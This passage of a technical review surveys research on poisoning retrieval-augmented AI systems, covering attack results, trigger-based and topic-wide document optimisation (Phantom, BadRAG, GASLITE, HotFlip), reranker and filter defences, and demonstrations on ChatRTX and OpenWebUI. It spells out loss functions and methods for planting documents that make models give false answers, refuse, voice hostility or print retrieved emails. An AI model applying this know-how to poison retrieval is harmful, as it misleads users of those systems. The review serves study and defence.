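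The attack worked better when the system retrieved more documents, because more of the hints then reached the model together. Pereira and colleagues retrieved at most five documents, the same as the number planted, so retrieving one more could always bring in another planted one. Their result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that retrieving more texts dilutes the poison, and it doesn't show what would happen with 50 results. A second, clean database and stronger retrievers weakened the attack.

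Spreading the claim across several documents makes each one harder to recognise as poison, but the attacker needs several of them to surface for the same query. An attacker who can plant only one document has to put the whole claim in it.

### What a reranker changes

Many production systems search in two steps. A fast retriever picks perhaps 100 candidates, then a slower model called a reranker reorders them and passes on the best few. Unlike a dense retriever, the rerankers in these tests read the query and the document together, so they can judge more closely whether the document answers the query.

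Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested this arrangement with 500 questions per dataset and five planted documents per question. They trained two small rerankers on ordinary questions and documents, with no examples of poisoning. They also wrote a new attack aimed at rerankers. Its black-box version uses a language model to write a focused passage in the style of an encyclopedia. The white-box version then changes about 1% of the characters to raise the reranker's score. These are the success rates on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B and one of the rerankers:

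| Attack | No reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to give the false answer | 67% | 2% |
| A false passage without the question | 37% | 28% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 73% | 35% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 86% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85% | 27% |
| New attack, black-box | 92% | 63% |
| New attack, white-box | 82% | 72% |

The reranker nearly eliminated the crude texts, although nobody had trained it to do so. But Yang and colleagues also describe appending the target question to every candidate before reranking, and the results seem to include this step. A planted copy of the question then gives no advantage, because every document has one. This fits the small drop for the false passage, which had no copy. Standard rerankers don't include this step, so they may give less protection than the table suggests.

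The protection also varied with the retriever. On HotpotQA, with Contriever doing the first search, the rewritten CorruptRAG succeeded 16% of the time after reranking. With ANCE, it succeeded 57% of the time, and the plain instruction succeeded 64% of the time. This is probably because ANCE supplied fewer good alternatives, and a reranker can only promote documents that the first search has found.

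With only one planted document, the white-box attack still succeeded for 59% of the Natural Questions targets and 32% of the MS-MARCO targets. It also worked, though usually somewhat less well, on a reranker other than the one the attacker had used to tune the text. The answering models in the main tests were all from 2024 and had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Without an attack or a reranker, Llama 3 8B correctly answered only a third of the Natural Questions targets, so these systems were already weak.

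### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

RAG Security Bench tests many attacks on the same system, which by default uses Contriever with cosine similarity to retrieve documents and GPT-4o mini to answer. Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks that aim for a false answer to one question, three that make the system refuse to answer one question, and three that make it refuse whenever a trigger appears in the query.

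On Natural Questions, the seven false-answer attacks succeeded 51–97% of the time. The trigger-based attacks varied far more, with AgentPoison succeeding 99% of the time, BadRAG 35% and Phantom 0%. AgentPoison has an advantage because it searches for a trigger that suits the retriever, while BadRAG and Phantom have to use one chosen beforehand. Ordinary users are unlikely to type AgentPoison's trigger by chance. When Zhang and colleagues switched from cosine similarity to the dot product, BadRAG's success rate rose to 81% and Phantom's to 97%. The dot product gives higher scores to longer vectors, so an attacker who tunes a text against the encoder can also raise its score by lengthening its vector.

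Trigger-based attacks can therefore be as effective as question-specific ones, but they depend more on the details of the search system. They also did worse when correct texts were added. With five more correct texts per question, none of the three attacks succeeded more than 5% of the time on Natural Questions. The comparison is rough because getting a model to say "I don't know" is a different task from getting it to state a chosen falsehood.

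The defences varied as much as the attacks. These are the success rates on Natural Questions for two question-specific attacks and one trigger-based attack:

| Defence | How it works | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, rewritten | AgentPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the query | 62% | 83% | 48% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes unnatural text | 60% | 89% | 100% |
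| Norm filter | Removes texts with unusually long vectors | 61% | 89% | 100% |
| InstructRAG | Has the model explain how the texts support its answer | 57% | 62% | 4% |
| AstuteRAG | Merges the texts with what the model already knows | 58% | 69% | 8% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each text separately, then combines the answers | 31% | 26% | 49% |
| TrustRAG | Filters groups of similar texts, then also uses the model's knowledge | 5% | 4% | 2% |

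Rewording the query halved AgentPoison's success, probably because it sometimes removed or altered the trigger. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG nearly stopped AgentPoison but were much less effective against false statements of fact. A model that can already answer the question is unlikely to output "I don't know" instead, but a plausible false answer is harder for it to reject.

TrustRAG did best against all three, but according to its logs, it often discarded every retrieved text, even when all were genuine. Under the false-answer attacks on HotpotQA, it brought accuracy on the target questions back to only 56–61%, compared with 92% with no attack and no defence. It did worse against the reranker attack by Yang and colleagues, which still succeeded 48% of the time on Natural Questions.

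### Newer models

Better models can help the attacker as well as the defender. Zhang and colleagues measured a 62% success rate on Natural Questions when GPT-4o mini wrote PoisonedRAG's false passages. Against the same answering model, the rate was 79% when GPT-4 wrote them and 84% when GPT-4.1 did. Zou and colleagues had used GPT-4 in the original paper, so the choice of model for writing the passages probably explains much of the gap between their 97% and the 62% in this benchmark. GPT-4.1 was no more resistant than GPT-4o mini as the answering model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, was the most resistant of the ten answering models tested.

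Larger models of the same generation can be harder to mislead. In the reranker study, the white-box attack succeeded on Natural Questions 83% of the time against Qwen2.5 7B and 67% against Qwen2.5 14B. Against Gemma 4 12B, the only 2026 model in the single-document studies, logic hijacking succeeded for 58% of targets on Natural Questions, 74% on HotpotQA and 24% on MS-MARCO. An older attack did better than logic hijacking on all three datasets. None of these rates is negligible, but Gemma 4 12B is a small open model, and the single-document studies did not test the leading commercial models of 2026.

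Stronger models have been tested against related attacks, with mixed results. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) corrupted a knowledge graph (a database of facts and their connections) that described which parts of a program call which others. Each of nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, accepted the false data in all 30 of its trials. This was a single scenario, and querying a database differs from running a search that returns several competing documents.

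*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) planted false technical write-ups for AI agents that solve security challenges. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some false claims that Opus 4 had accepted, but other claims still worked. When the attack failed, it was often because the agent had read the claim and reasoned that it was wrong. Stronger models seem to resist better when they know enough to refute a claim or can check it, so they are probably most vulnerable to false claims about private or obscure facts. Recent models can also retrieve poison without acting on it. In one *MemoryDojo* (2026) test of agent memory, GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the poison every time but acted as the attacker wanted in only 15% of tasks.

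### Systems that search several times

An agent that searches repeatedly can look for confirmation before it answers. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, most of them built on 2026 models, with up to ten rounds of searching and reading. The collection held 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted ones that promoted invented brands. The planted pages had three levels of persuasiveness, from bare claims to pages with apparent ratings, certificates and user feedback.

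The agents were substantially less likely to recommend an invented brand when they searched repeatedly than when they retrieved only once. Repeated searching didn't consistently make them better at recognising false evidence, and they got worse at this as the planted pages appeared to support each other. Prompting the agents to be cautious made them check more often, but checking seldom led them to abandon a false claim they had already accepted. A second search helps only if it finds independent evidence, and an attacker who has planted several pages can supply apparent confirmation.

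Repeated searching also makes it harder to target a dormant document at chosen queries. The agent writes its own search queries, which may differ from the user's question and from one run to the next. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested Co-STORM, a system that writes reports from web searches, by adding about 13 words to a search result from a site where users post content. The altered result appeared in the searches for 60.6% of queries, and the final report mentioned the planted content for 30.7%. The paper calls appearing in the searches the bottleneck, but even when the altered result did appear, about half of the reports left the planted content out.

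Zhang and colleagues found a similar difficulty with chat systems that rewrite each question to include the earlier conversation. Poisoning worked less well there because the rewritten query no longer matched the one the attacker had prepared for. FLARE, which searches only when the model is unsure of its own answer, was also much more resistant, since a planted document can't affect an answer if the system doesn't search.

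## How can a document surface for one word or topic and nothing else?

Attacks on single questions rely on the attacker knowing roughly what the user will type. An attacker who targets everyone asking about a certain brand knows only that their queries will share the brand's name, so the document has to surface for that name.

With a dense retriever, the attacker needs a document whose vector scores high for queries that mention the brand and low for the rest. Published attacks define this vector in two ways. Phantom and BadRAG, two trigger-based attacks in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, reward similarity to queries with the trigger and penalise similarity to queries without it. Ben-Tov and Sharif's GASLITE rewards similarity to queries on the chosen topic without penalising similarity to other queries.

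### Rewarding the trigger and penalising its absence

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, start from n ordinary queries that lack the trigger and need not have anything to do with each other. They append the trigger to each query, which gives n pairs that differ only in the trigger. They then look for the document p that minimises

loss = (1/n) × sum over i = 1 … n of [ Sim(p, qᵢ) − Sim(p, qᵢ + trigger) ]

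The loss falls as the document becomes more similar to queries containing the trigger or less similar to the same queries without it. The two queries in each pair differ only in the trigger, so their subject matter largely cancels out, leaving the shift that the trigger causes in a query's vector. The loss is lowest when the document's vector points in the direction of the average shift.

BadRAG compares the same two groups of queries with a contrastive loss, a type of formula that developers also use to train encoders. Let aᵢ be the document's score for query i with the trigger, and bⱼ its score for query j without it. BadRAG minimises the average over i of

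log( 1 + sum over j of exp(bⱼ − aᵢ) )

The exponential in BadRAG's loss gives the most weight to the plain queries that score highest, since these come closest to retrieving the document. In Phantom's loss, a very low score for one plain query can offset a high score for another, although the document might then surface for the second one.

BadRAG can also target a topic through a group of related words. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of the topic "Republican", for which the attacker collects terms such as "Red States" and "Pro-Life". Related words can still move a query's vector in quite different directions, so one document may not surface for all of them. BadRAG therefore makes a document for each word, groups the documents whose vectors are close, and merges each group into one document that it optimises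 again.

### Aiming at the average query

GASLITE needs no plain queries. The attacker collects or generates a sample of queries on the topic, computes their vectors and takes the average. The document should then maximise

Sim = (average vector of the topic's queries) · (vector of the document)

With dot products, a document's score against the average of the sampled query vectors equals its average score across those queries. If the attacker can plant several documents, GASLITE divides the queries into the same number of clusters and aims one document at the centre of each.

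Nothing in this objective keeps the document from surfacing for other queries. As with PoisonedRAG, if it doesn't surface for them, that is because its subject is narrow and genuine documents outrank it.

### A worked example

Suppose an encoder produces vectors of only three numbers. A query about battery life has the vector (1, 0, 0), and one about delivery times has (0, 1, 0). When the user adds a brand name to each query, the vectors become (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). All four vectors have length 1. The third number reflects the brand, and the number for each query's original subject falls only from 1 to 0.8.

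Adding the trigger changes the first query by (−0.2, 0, 0.6) and the second by (0, −0.2, 0.6). The average change is (−0.1, −0.1, 0.6). Scaling it to length 1 gives (−0.16, −0.16, 0.97), the vector that minimizes Phantom's loss. It scores 0.8 × (−0.16) + 0.6 × 0.97 = 0.45 for either query with the trigger and −0.16 without it. BadRAG's loss gives the same vector here because the two queries are mirror images.

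The average of the two queries with the trigger is (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), which becomes (0.49, 0.49, 0.73) when scaled to length 1. A document with that scaled vector scores 0.82 against queries with the trigger and 0.49 against queries without it.

Whether either document surfaces depends on the score it has to beat, which is that of the k-th best genuine document.

| Planted document | With trigger | Without trigger | If genuine documents score 0.4 | If genuine documents score 0.6 |
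|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for Phantom's loss | 0.45 | −0.16 | Surfaces only with the trigger | Never surfaces |
| Average vector | 0.82 | 0.49 | Surfaces for all four queries | Surfaces only with the trigger |

Only the Phantom document is selective when genuine documents score 0.4, but it is never retrieved, and so has no effect, when they score 0.6. At 0.6, the average-vector document is the only planted document the retriever ever returns.

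### Silence against reach

Queries with the trigger overlap in meaning with plain queries, because a question about a brand's battery life is also about battery life. Making a document less similar to the plain queries therefore also makes it somewhat less similar to the ones with the trigger. The Phantom document has a wider gap between its two scores than the average-vector document (0.62 against 0.34), but it scores much lower on queries with the trigger.

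The better document for the attacker depends on the corpus, which the attacker usually can't read. If many genuine pages discuss the brand, the planted document needs a high score to surface for queries that name it. Those pages don't necessarily stop it from surfacing for other queries. Suppose the score to beat is 0.6 for queries that name the brand, but only 0.4 for queries about delivery times, because the corpus has little on that topic. The average-vector document then also surfaces for delivery questions that don't name the brand.

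An attacker can also choose a middle option by halving the weight of the plain queries in the loss. The resulting document has the vector (0.24, 0.24, 0.94) and scores 0.75 with the trigger and 0.24 without it, so it would be selective in both columns of the table. Phantom's loss pushes the plain scores below zero, although any score under 0.4 would have been enough. A defender therefore shouldn't assume that hiding a document from plain queries always prevents it from surfacing for the trigger.

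The trade-off changes again if the retriever uses the dot product without rescaling vectors to length 1. Doubling the length of the Phantom document's vector doubles its scores to 0.91 with the trigger, which now beats genuine documents at 0.6, and −0.32 without it, which is even further from surfacing. Doubling the average-vector document's length gives 1.65 and 0.97, so it surfaces for everything. Extra length helps a document that already scores below zero for plain queries, but makes other documents less dormant.

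This probably explains much of why Phantom and BadRAG both did far better with the dot product than with cosine similarity in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Phantom's loss also directly favors longer vectors, because once the score with the trigger exceeds the score without it, lengthening the vector widens the gap. With a real encoder, an attacker can't choose any vector or any length, so the three-number example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

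### From a vector to a text

The attacker can only plant text, and an encoder doesn't convert vectors back into text. The attacker therefore has to search for words that produce the desired vector, and all three attacks do this with versions of a method called HotFlip.

The search starts with a string of placeholders or arbitrary words. The encoder reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to small changes in those numbers at each position. The attacker can then estimate, with little computation, how the loss would change if any other token in the vocabulary were put at that position. The estimate is rough because swapping a token is not a small change, so the better versions of the search run the encoder on the most promising candidates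 and keep whichever works best. They then move to another position and repeat, often for thousands of swaps.

GASLITE makes three changes to this. It replaces several tokens per round, averages the gradient over random variations of the text so the estimate depends less on one wording, and checks that the chosen tokens, once written out as text, still split into the same tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that an earlier attack often failed this check. Its search had found an effective list of tokens, but the system split the resulting text differently and computed a different vector. Leaving out any one of the three changes lowered the success rate by 5–16%.

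*Topic-FlipRAG* (2025), a later attack, uses a similar method to target a whole topic. It first adds general information about the topic to a document, then appends a string that it finds by combining the gradients for all of the topic's queries. It computes these gradients on a public ranking model, which stands in for the retriever under attack.

None of these searches requires the text to make sense. They usually produce an ordinary message with a run of disconnected words attached. A person who opened the document would notice them, but people have few reasons to open a dormant document.

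### One document for one brand name

Chaudhari and colleagues tested Phantom mainly on MS-MARCO, using the Contriever encoder and retrieving the top five results. They planted one document per trigger. The triggers were names that people type anyway, such as Netflix, Xbox and LeBron James, so the attacker did not have to get users to include a strange phrase. For each trigger, they took 25 real queries containing it and ran the experiment three times.

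The planted document missed the top five for 0% of Spotify queries, 3% for Netflix, 4% for LeBron James, 9% for iPhone and Amazon, and 11% for Xbox. These samples were small, at 25 queries per run. With 75 queries per run, the failure rates were 7% for iPhone, 6% for Netflix and 12% for Xbox. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with other triggers, failure rates ranged from 0% to 17%.

Another part of the document steers the model's output after retrieval. Chaudhari and colleagues mostly tried to make the model either refuse to answer or express a hostile opinion of the brand or person, using three triggers for each aim.

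| Model | Refuses without attack | Refuses with attack | Hostile opinion with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 51–52% | 87–93% | 80–91% |
| Vicuna 7B | 13–33% | 88–100% | 81–89% |
| Gemma 7B | 49–57% | 67–85% | 83–84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7–19% | 75–93% | 85–96% |

The opinion column is the clearer evidence, because no model gave the hostile opinion without an attack. The refusal figures overstate the attack's effect on the two Gemma models, which already refused about half of the queries. Gemma 7B refused 57% of the Spotify queries without an attack and 67% with one, although the planted document surfaced every time. In the opinion test, some models, Llama 3 in particular, opened with the hostile sentence and then answered the question properly.

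The attack was less effective against larger models. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 51–68% of the queries, while GPT-4 refused 11–25%. There is no refusal rate without the attack for comparison, so some of GPT-4's refusals may have been unrelated to the planted document. In this test the retriever was easier to attack than the best model, GPT-4, which received the document in at least nine cases out of ten but usually answered anyway. All of the models tested are at least two years old.

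Documents that simply repeated a trigger ("Xbox", "Netflix" or "LeBron James") before the same instruction never reached the top five. Copying the whole question had been enough for PoisonedRAG, but a trigger is only part of what a query means, and MS-MARCO contains many genuine passages that match both the trigger and the rest of the question. Even optimised text often failed when it was short. For the Xbox trigger, the failure rate was 82% with 32 tokens, 56% with 64, 4% with 128 and zero with 256.

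### Which words can serve as triggers

A word is a good trigger only if it moves the query's vector far enough. For Chaudhari and colleagues, this means that some document vector must score higher than the lowest-ranked retrieved document for every query with the word, and lower for every query without it. They looked for a way to predict this without running the attack. They used 198 words from MS-MARCO queries and, for each word, took 50 queries that contained it and 50 that did not.

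A simple linear classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly for nearly every word, but this is not very informative because encoder vectors often have 768 numbers. In that many dimensions, a flat boundary can split almost any 100 points into any two groups. The researchers instead used the distance between the two groups' average vectors, which predicted success reasonably well, especially for words with very large or very small distances.

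For vectors of length 1, the widest average gap any document can achieve between its two scores equals the distance between the averages. In the worked example, that distance is 0.62, and the Phantom document's scores differ by the same amount. If a word barely shifts the query, the attacker can achieve only a small gap, however good the search is.

Chaudhari and colleagues called a word viable if the attack succeeded more than once, and about half of the 198 words were viable. The failure rates of 0–11% therefore apply to distinctive names, and an attacker targeting an arbitrary word would often do much worse. AgentPoison avoids this problem because its trigger is chosen as part of the attack.

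Failure rates also depend on the encoder. With DPR, another dense retriever, failures rose to 29–62%, even with 256 tokens. With the version of Contriever trained further on MS-MARCO, failures were 7% for LeBron James but 40% for Netflix and 48% for Xbox. A document made for the original Contriever reached the top five only 16% of the time on that version, and never on DPR or ANCE. But a document tuned with MS-MARCO queries still reached the top five every time when planted in Natural Questions, so knowing which encoder the system uses apparently matters far more to an attacker than knowing what the corpus contains.

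### The test on ChatRTX

NVIDIA's ChatRTX answers questions from the files on a user's own computer. The company does not disclose which retriever it uses, so Chaudhari and colleagues made their documents using the retriever Contriever and hoped they would also work on ChatRTX's. In the first test, they added one file to the small collection of gaming articles that comes with the program and used "Xbox" as the trigger. The file ranked first, and the model, a compressed version of Mistral 7B, replied with hostility towards Xbox.

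The second test used about 50,000 emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron and the trigger word "credit", which is common there. When a question contained the word, the model printed the retrieved emails in full. A similar question that asked about finance tips but didn't contain the word did not retrieve the planted file. The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA.

These were demonstrations on a handful of questions, with no success rates. Their success is a little surprising, because the documents transferred badly to other encoders in the main experiments. The undisclosed retriever may resemble Contriever. The small collections may also have helped, since a planted document has much less competition among a few gaming articles or 50,000 emails than among 8 million passages. ChatRTX also passes four documents to the model, so a planted document only had to rank in the top four.

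The finance question is also the closest these results come to testing whether a document stays unretrieved when the trigger is absent. The failure rate counts only queries that contain the trigger, so a low rate is no evidence that the search achieved this, which Phantom's loss is meant to encourage.

### Ten documents for a topic

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GASLITE on nine retrievers and eight topics, including Harry Potter, again using MS-MARCO. For each topic, they built the attack from half of the real queries and tested it on the other half. They planted ten documents among 8.8 million. Each document began with a fixed negative statement about the topic, followed by about 100 optimised tokens.

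On six of the nine retrievers, a document planted with GASLITE reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries, averaged over the topics. The message alone did far worse, and so did a document stuffed with sample queries, except on Contriever. The obvious way to extend PoisonedRAG's trick from one question to a topic therefore mostly fails. GASLITE reached the top 100 for almost every query on all nine retrievers. Many of its failures to reach the top ten were therefore near misses, and a system that passes more documents to the model or to a reranker would let in more planted documents.

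The attack worked much better on narrow targets. When the attacker knew the exact query, one document ranked first every time on every retriever, even though its message was an unrelated toxic statement. When the target was all of MS-MARCO's queries, 100 documents reached the top ten for only about 5–20% of them on most retrievers. Queries on unrelated topics are too spread out for a single vector to be close to many of them, as it can be for questions about Harry Potter.

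To see whether a better search would have helped, Ben-Tov and Sharif also inserted the ideal vectors directly, as if the attacker had found text that matched each cluster's average exactly. GASLITE achieved most of the success of these vectors on every retriever. The main limit on the attack is therefore how widely a topic's queries spread around their average, and a better search for words would add little unless it also used a better objective.

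### Why some retrievers are easier to attack

Contriever, the default retriever in the PoisonedRAG and Phantom experiments, was unusually vulnerable to attack. With it, one GASLITE document reached the top ten for every unseen query on a topic. Ben-Tov and Sharif warn that results on Contriever don't represent other retrievers, which is a reason to treat Phantom's low failure rates with caution.

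The researchers found that models using the dot product were generally more vulnerable than those using cosine similarity, and that attacks succeeded more often when the planted documents had longer vectors. With Contriever and a single known query, a document stuffed with copies of the query scored 1.4 on average, while GASLITE's scored 3.5. Under cosine similarity, no document can score above 1. But the dot product alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a model is. On one dot-product model, a version of MPNet, the search could not lengthen the vectors nearly as much, and the researchers don't know why.

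Cosine models also differed from one another, with E5 consistently easier to attack than MiniLM. E5's vectors crowd into a narrow part of the space, so even random texts have high similarity, whereas vectors spread evenly over all directions would have an average similarity near zero. The crowding brings a topic's queries closer together, so one document can cover more of them. Ben-Tov and Sharif saw crowding and vulnerability occur together across their models but did not test whether one causes the other. The crowding also doesn't imply that documents planted for E5 surface more often for other subjects, because the genuine documents crowd together as well.

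Newer encoders built on large language models were not clearly more resistant to topic attacks. Qwen3-Embedding was about as vulnerable as the average of the original nine encoders, as was GTE-ModernBERT, a recent encoder of the more traditional kind. Stella, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters, was slightly more robust.

### Competing products and a working chat system

In one case study, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and tried to promote it to people shopping for a phone. They used E5 for retrieval and added 200 passages promoting real brands, including direct answers to likely questions, to the 8.8 million in MS-MARCO. Ten plain advertisements for the invented phone never reached the top ten. With GASLITE's text attached, they reached it for 76% of unseen shopping queries. Passages mentioning Apple or the iPhone appeared for 75%, but the corpus contained about 115,000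 of them. The advertisements promoted the phone as one that deletes its owner's most important photos, so their ranking did not depend on a persuasive message.

The other case study used OpenWebUI, a popular program for running a private chat assistant with its own document collection. The researchers loaded the seven Harry Potter books and hid ten planted passages at random places in the first one. They had built the passages earlier from MS-MARCO queries about Harry Potter, and did not adapt them to the books or to how OpenWebUI splits documents. The program's default encoder was MiniLM, which GASLITE had found harder to attack than E5. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers.

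They asked 20 questions about how the books present Harry. For 13 of them (65%), at least one planted passage was among the three results given to the model, compared with 5% when the passages contained only the negative message. The answer turned negative towards Harry for 7 questions (35%), and for none without the optimised text. With only 20 questions, the true rates could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower. But the passages still worked after being cut up and mixed with text from the novel, and on a corpus and questions the attacker had never seen.

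All 20 questions and all the books in the collection were about Harry Potter. The test could show that the passages surfaced when they should, but it included no questions for which they should have stayed hidden.

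## Are lexical or dense retrievers easier to poison?

Phantom, BadRAG and GASLITE all attack dense retrievers, so their results don't show whether a retriever that searches by shared words, such as BM25, would be safer. BM25 is much harder than a dense retriever to poison with text designed to surface for many unrelated queries, but about as easy to poison with a document that copies the user's question. Trigger and topic documents fall between these two cases, and there seem to be no published tests of them on lexical retrievers.

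### Passages meant for every query

The best-known evidence in favour of lexical search comes from *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), in which Zhong, Huang and colleagues introduced the universal attack. They sorted training questions from Natural Questions into clusters and made one passage per cluster, using HotFlip to raise the passage's average similarity to that cluster's questions. They then counted how many of 3,452 unseen questions returned at least one planted passage in the top 20 results.

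| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, trained further on MS-MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| ColBERT | 0.1% | 8.5% | 20.1% |
| BM25 | – | – | 0% |

ColBERT keeps a vector for every token instead of one for the whole text. Its figures are for 250-token passages, while those for the other dense retrievers are for 50-token passages.

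With ten passages, the attack reached 98.1% of the questions on Contriever but only 3.8% on the DPR model trained on Natural Questions. The difference between these two dense retrievers is far larger than that between the DPR model and BM25. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, the attack reached at least half of the questions on each of the five single-vector retrievers, including DPR.

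The 0% for BM25 comes from two attempts with 50 passages each. In one, Zhong and colleagues reused the passages they had made for Contriever. This is a weak test, because passages made for one dense retriever almost never worked on another either. In the other attempt, they searched for passages with high BM25 scores, but each result was just repeated words, such as "what" 50 times.

### Why one vector can be close to many queries

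Suppose n query vectors all have length 1, and two different queries have an average cosine similarity of c. The average of the vectors then has a length given by

(length of the average)² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × c

If c is 0.36 and there are many queries, their average vector has a length of about 0.6. A document vector of length 1 in the same direction has an average similarity of about 0.6 to the queries, while two typical queries have a similarity of only 0.36. The document is closer to the queries than they are to each other because its vector contains only what they have in common.

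This may still not be enough if the genuine documents score higher than 0.6. Under the dot product, a longer vector can make up the difference, as in the earlier three-number example.

Vector length seems to explain most of Contriever's weakness. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length of every passage's vector at 1.75, the success rate of 50 planted passages fell from 99.4% to 0.6%. The share of questions for which Contriever found a correct passage fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%. An attacker who expected the cap might do better. DPR and ANCE also use the dot product but were much harder to attack, so dot-product scoring is only part of the explanation.

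### Why shared words don't reach as far

A passage's average BM25 score over a set of queries is the sum, over the words in the passage, of

(share of queries that contain the word) × IDF × (the fraction that grows with repeats)

A 50-token passage can hold at most 50 different words. Questions about unrelated subjects mostly share words like "what" and "the", which have a low IDF. High-IDF words, such as names, each occur in very few questions.

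Suppose "what" occurs in 5% of the 2.7 million passages in Natural Questions. Its IDF is then 3.0, so a planted passage that only repeats "what" can never score more than 3.0, however many copies it contains. If a user asks what a certain town is known for, and 100 genuine passages name the town, the name has an IDF of 10.2. A passage of average length that mentions it once scores 5.4 for that word alone. The genuine passages therefore outrank the planted one and keep it out of the top 20.

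But repeating one word 50 times is a poor strategy under BM25's formula. In a passage of average length, the fiftieth copy of a word adds only 0.035% of that word's IDF to the score, while the first copy of a different word adds 53% of its IDF. A better search would have mixed in other words from the cluster. So the 0% shows only that this search failed, not that every lexical attack on a group of similar queries would fail. Under the formula, one short passage is still very unlikely to surface for questions on all subjects.

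### Copying the query

BM25 loses its advantage when the attacker knows the query. Sung and colleagues tested this by planting five documents per query, each consisting of the query followed by an unrelated instruction. In the main test, the corpus held the planted documents for only one query at a time, about 0.1% of all its documents.

They compared BM25 with latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older vector method that compresses a document's word counts into 64 numbers. They also tested a hybrid that combined the two by reciprocal rank fusion, and BGE-small, a modern dense retriever. The table shows how often a planted document reached the top ten, and the ranking quality (nDCG) before and after the attack. An nDCG of 1 means the documents are ranked from most to least relevant.

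| Retriever | SciFact: surfaced | SciFact: ranking quality | NFCorpus: surfaced | NFCorpus: ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100% | 0.662 → 0.255 | 87.6% | 0.308 → 0.181 |
| LSA | 100% | 0.295 → 0.119 | 82.4% | 0.221 → 0.131 |
| Hybrid of BM25 and LSA | 100% | 0.465 → 0.183 | 91.0% | 0.267 → 0.160 |
| BGE-small | 100% | 0.713 → 0.271 | 98.8% | 0.345 → 0.205 |

BM25 and BGE-small lost almost the same share of their ranking quality: 61% and 62% on SciFact, and 41% each on NFCorpus. Combining BM25 with LSA didn't help, because a copy of the query ranks high in both lists. On NFCorpus, the hybrid returned planted documents more often than either BM25 or LSA alone. A single planted document reached the hybrid's top ten for every SciFact query and for 88.9% of NFCorpus queries.

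BM25's lower figure on NFCorpus probably has to do with the short queries. Without very common words, they average only 2.5 words, so many genuine documents contain every query word and repeat those words more often than the planted copy does.

Both collections are small, with 5,183 and 3,633 documents, so a planted document had little competition. In *SearchInject*, a related study, an overlapping team (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) planted four kinds of page for 300 SciFact queries and found slightly lower rates. The pages reached the top ten 94.1% of the time with BM25, 91.6% with a hybrid and 84.5% with LSA. BM25 was the most exposed of the three, but LSA is a poor stand-in for a modern dense retriever. In the test by Sung and colleagues, LSA's ranking quality on the clean SciFact corpus was less than half of BM25's.

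The attacker doesn't need the whole query. On the hybrid, two random words of a long SciFact query, about a fifth of the words that counted, were enough 39.5% of the time, and four were enough 89.5% of the time. The rates for short queries are less informative, because two words brought 84.8% exposure on NFCorpus but were the entire query for 57.6% of the queries there. Sung and colleagues give these partial-query results only for the hybrid, so it isn't clear whether BM25 or LSA is more sensitive to a few correct words.

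### What else the document contains

Some documents that contain the query fall short of the near-perfect rates for copied queries. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) inserted queries into randomly chosen passages about other subjects, planted one such passage at a time in MS-MARCO, and tested five dense retrievers. The table shows how often the passage reached the top five results.

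| Dense retriever | Query inserted once | Twice | Three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 1.6% | 28.5% | 42.9% |
| BGE-large | 1.4% | 19.6% | 34.0% |
| E5 | 0% | 31.3% | 46.8% |
| E5, before supervised training | 18.4% | 28.7% | 37.5% |
| Arctic | 4.3% | 34.8% | 42.5% |

A dense retriever's vector represents the whole text, so adding unrelated material moves it away from the query, while repeating the query moves it back. The larger BGE model was somewhat more robust than the smaller one in this test, but Tamber and Lin did not find that larger or more accurate models were generally more robust.

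Unrelated text affects BM25 scores much less, because BM25 counts words outside the query only toward the document's length. For a ten-word question in a corpus where the average document has 100 words, with k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, a document that contains only the question gets 0.63 of each word's IDF. If the attacker adds 90 words that aren't in the question, on any topic, it gets 0.53, which is about 17% lower.

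The test by Sung and colleagues fits this. On SciFact, adding the unrelated instruction to a bare copy of the query did not change the damage under BM25. On NFCorpus, it noticeably reduced the damage under LSA and BGE-small. An attacker whose message has nothing to do with the query, such as an advertisement or a command to the model, may therefore find a lexical retriever easier to poison. PoisonedRAG's false passages are about the same subject as the question, so a lexical retriever gives them little of this advantage.

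With a dense retriever, the attacker can also start from a relevant passage instead of an unrelated one. Tamber and Lin took the passage that ranked first for a query and added a random sentence to the start of a copy. The altered copy reached the top five 33–66% of the time, without the query being inserted into it.

### The cost of rejecting close matches

If planted documents repeat the query, a defender could reject documents that contain too many of its words. Sung and colleagues tried this on their hybrid, rejecting any candidate that contained more than a set share of the query's words, with rare words counting more.

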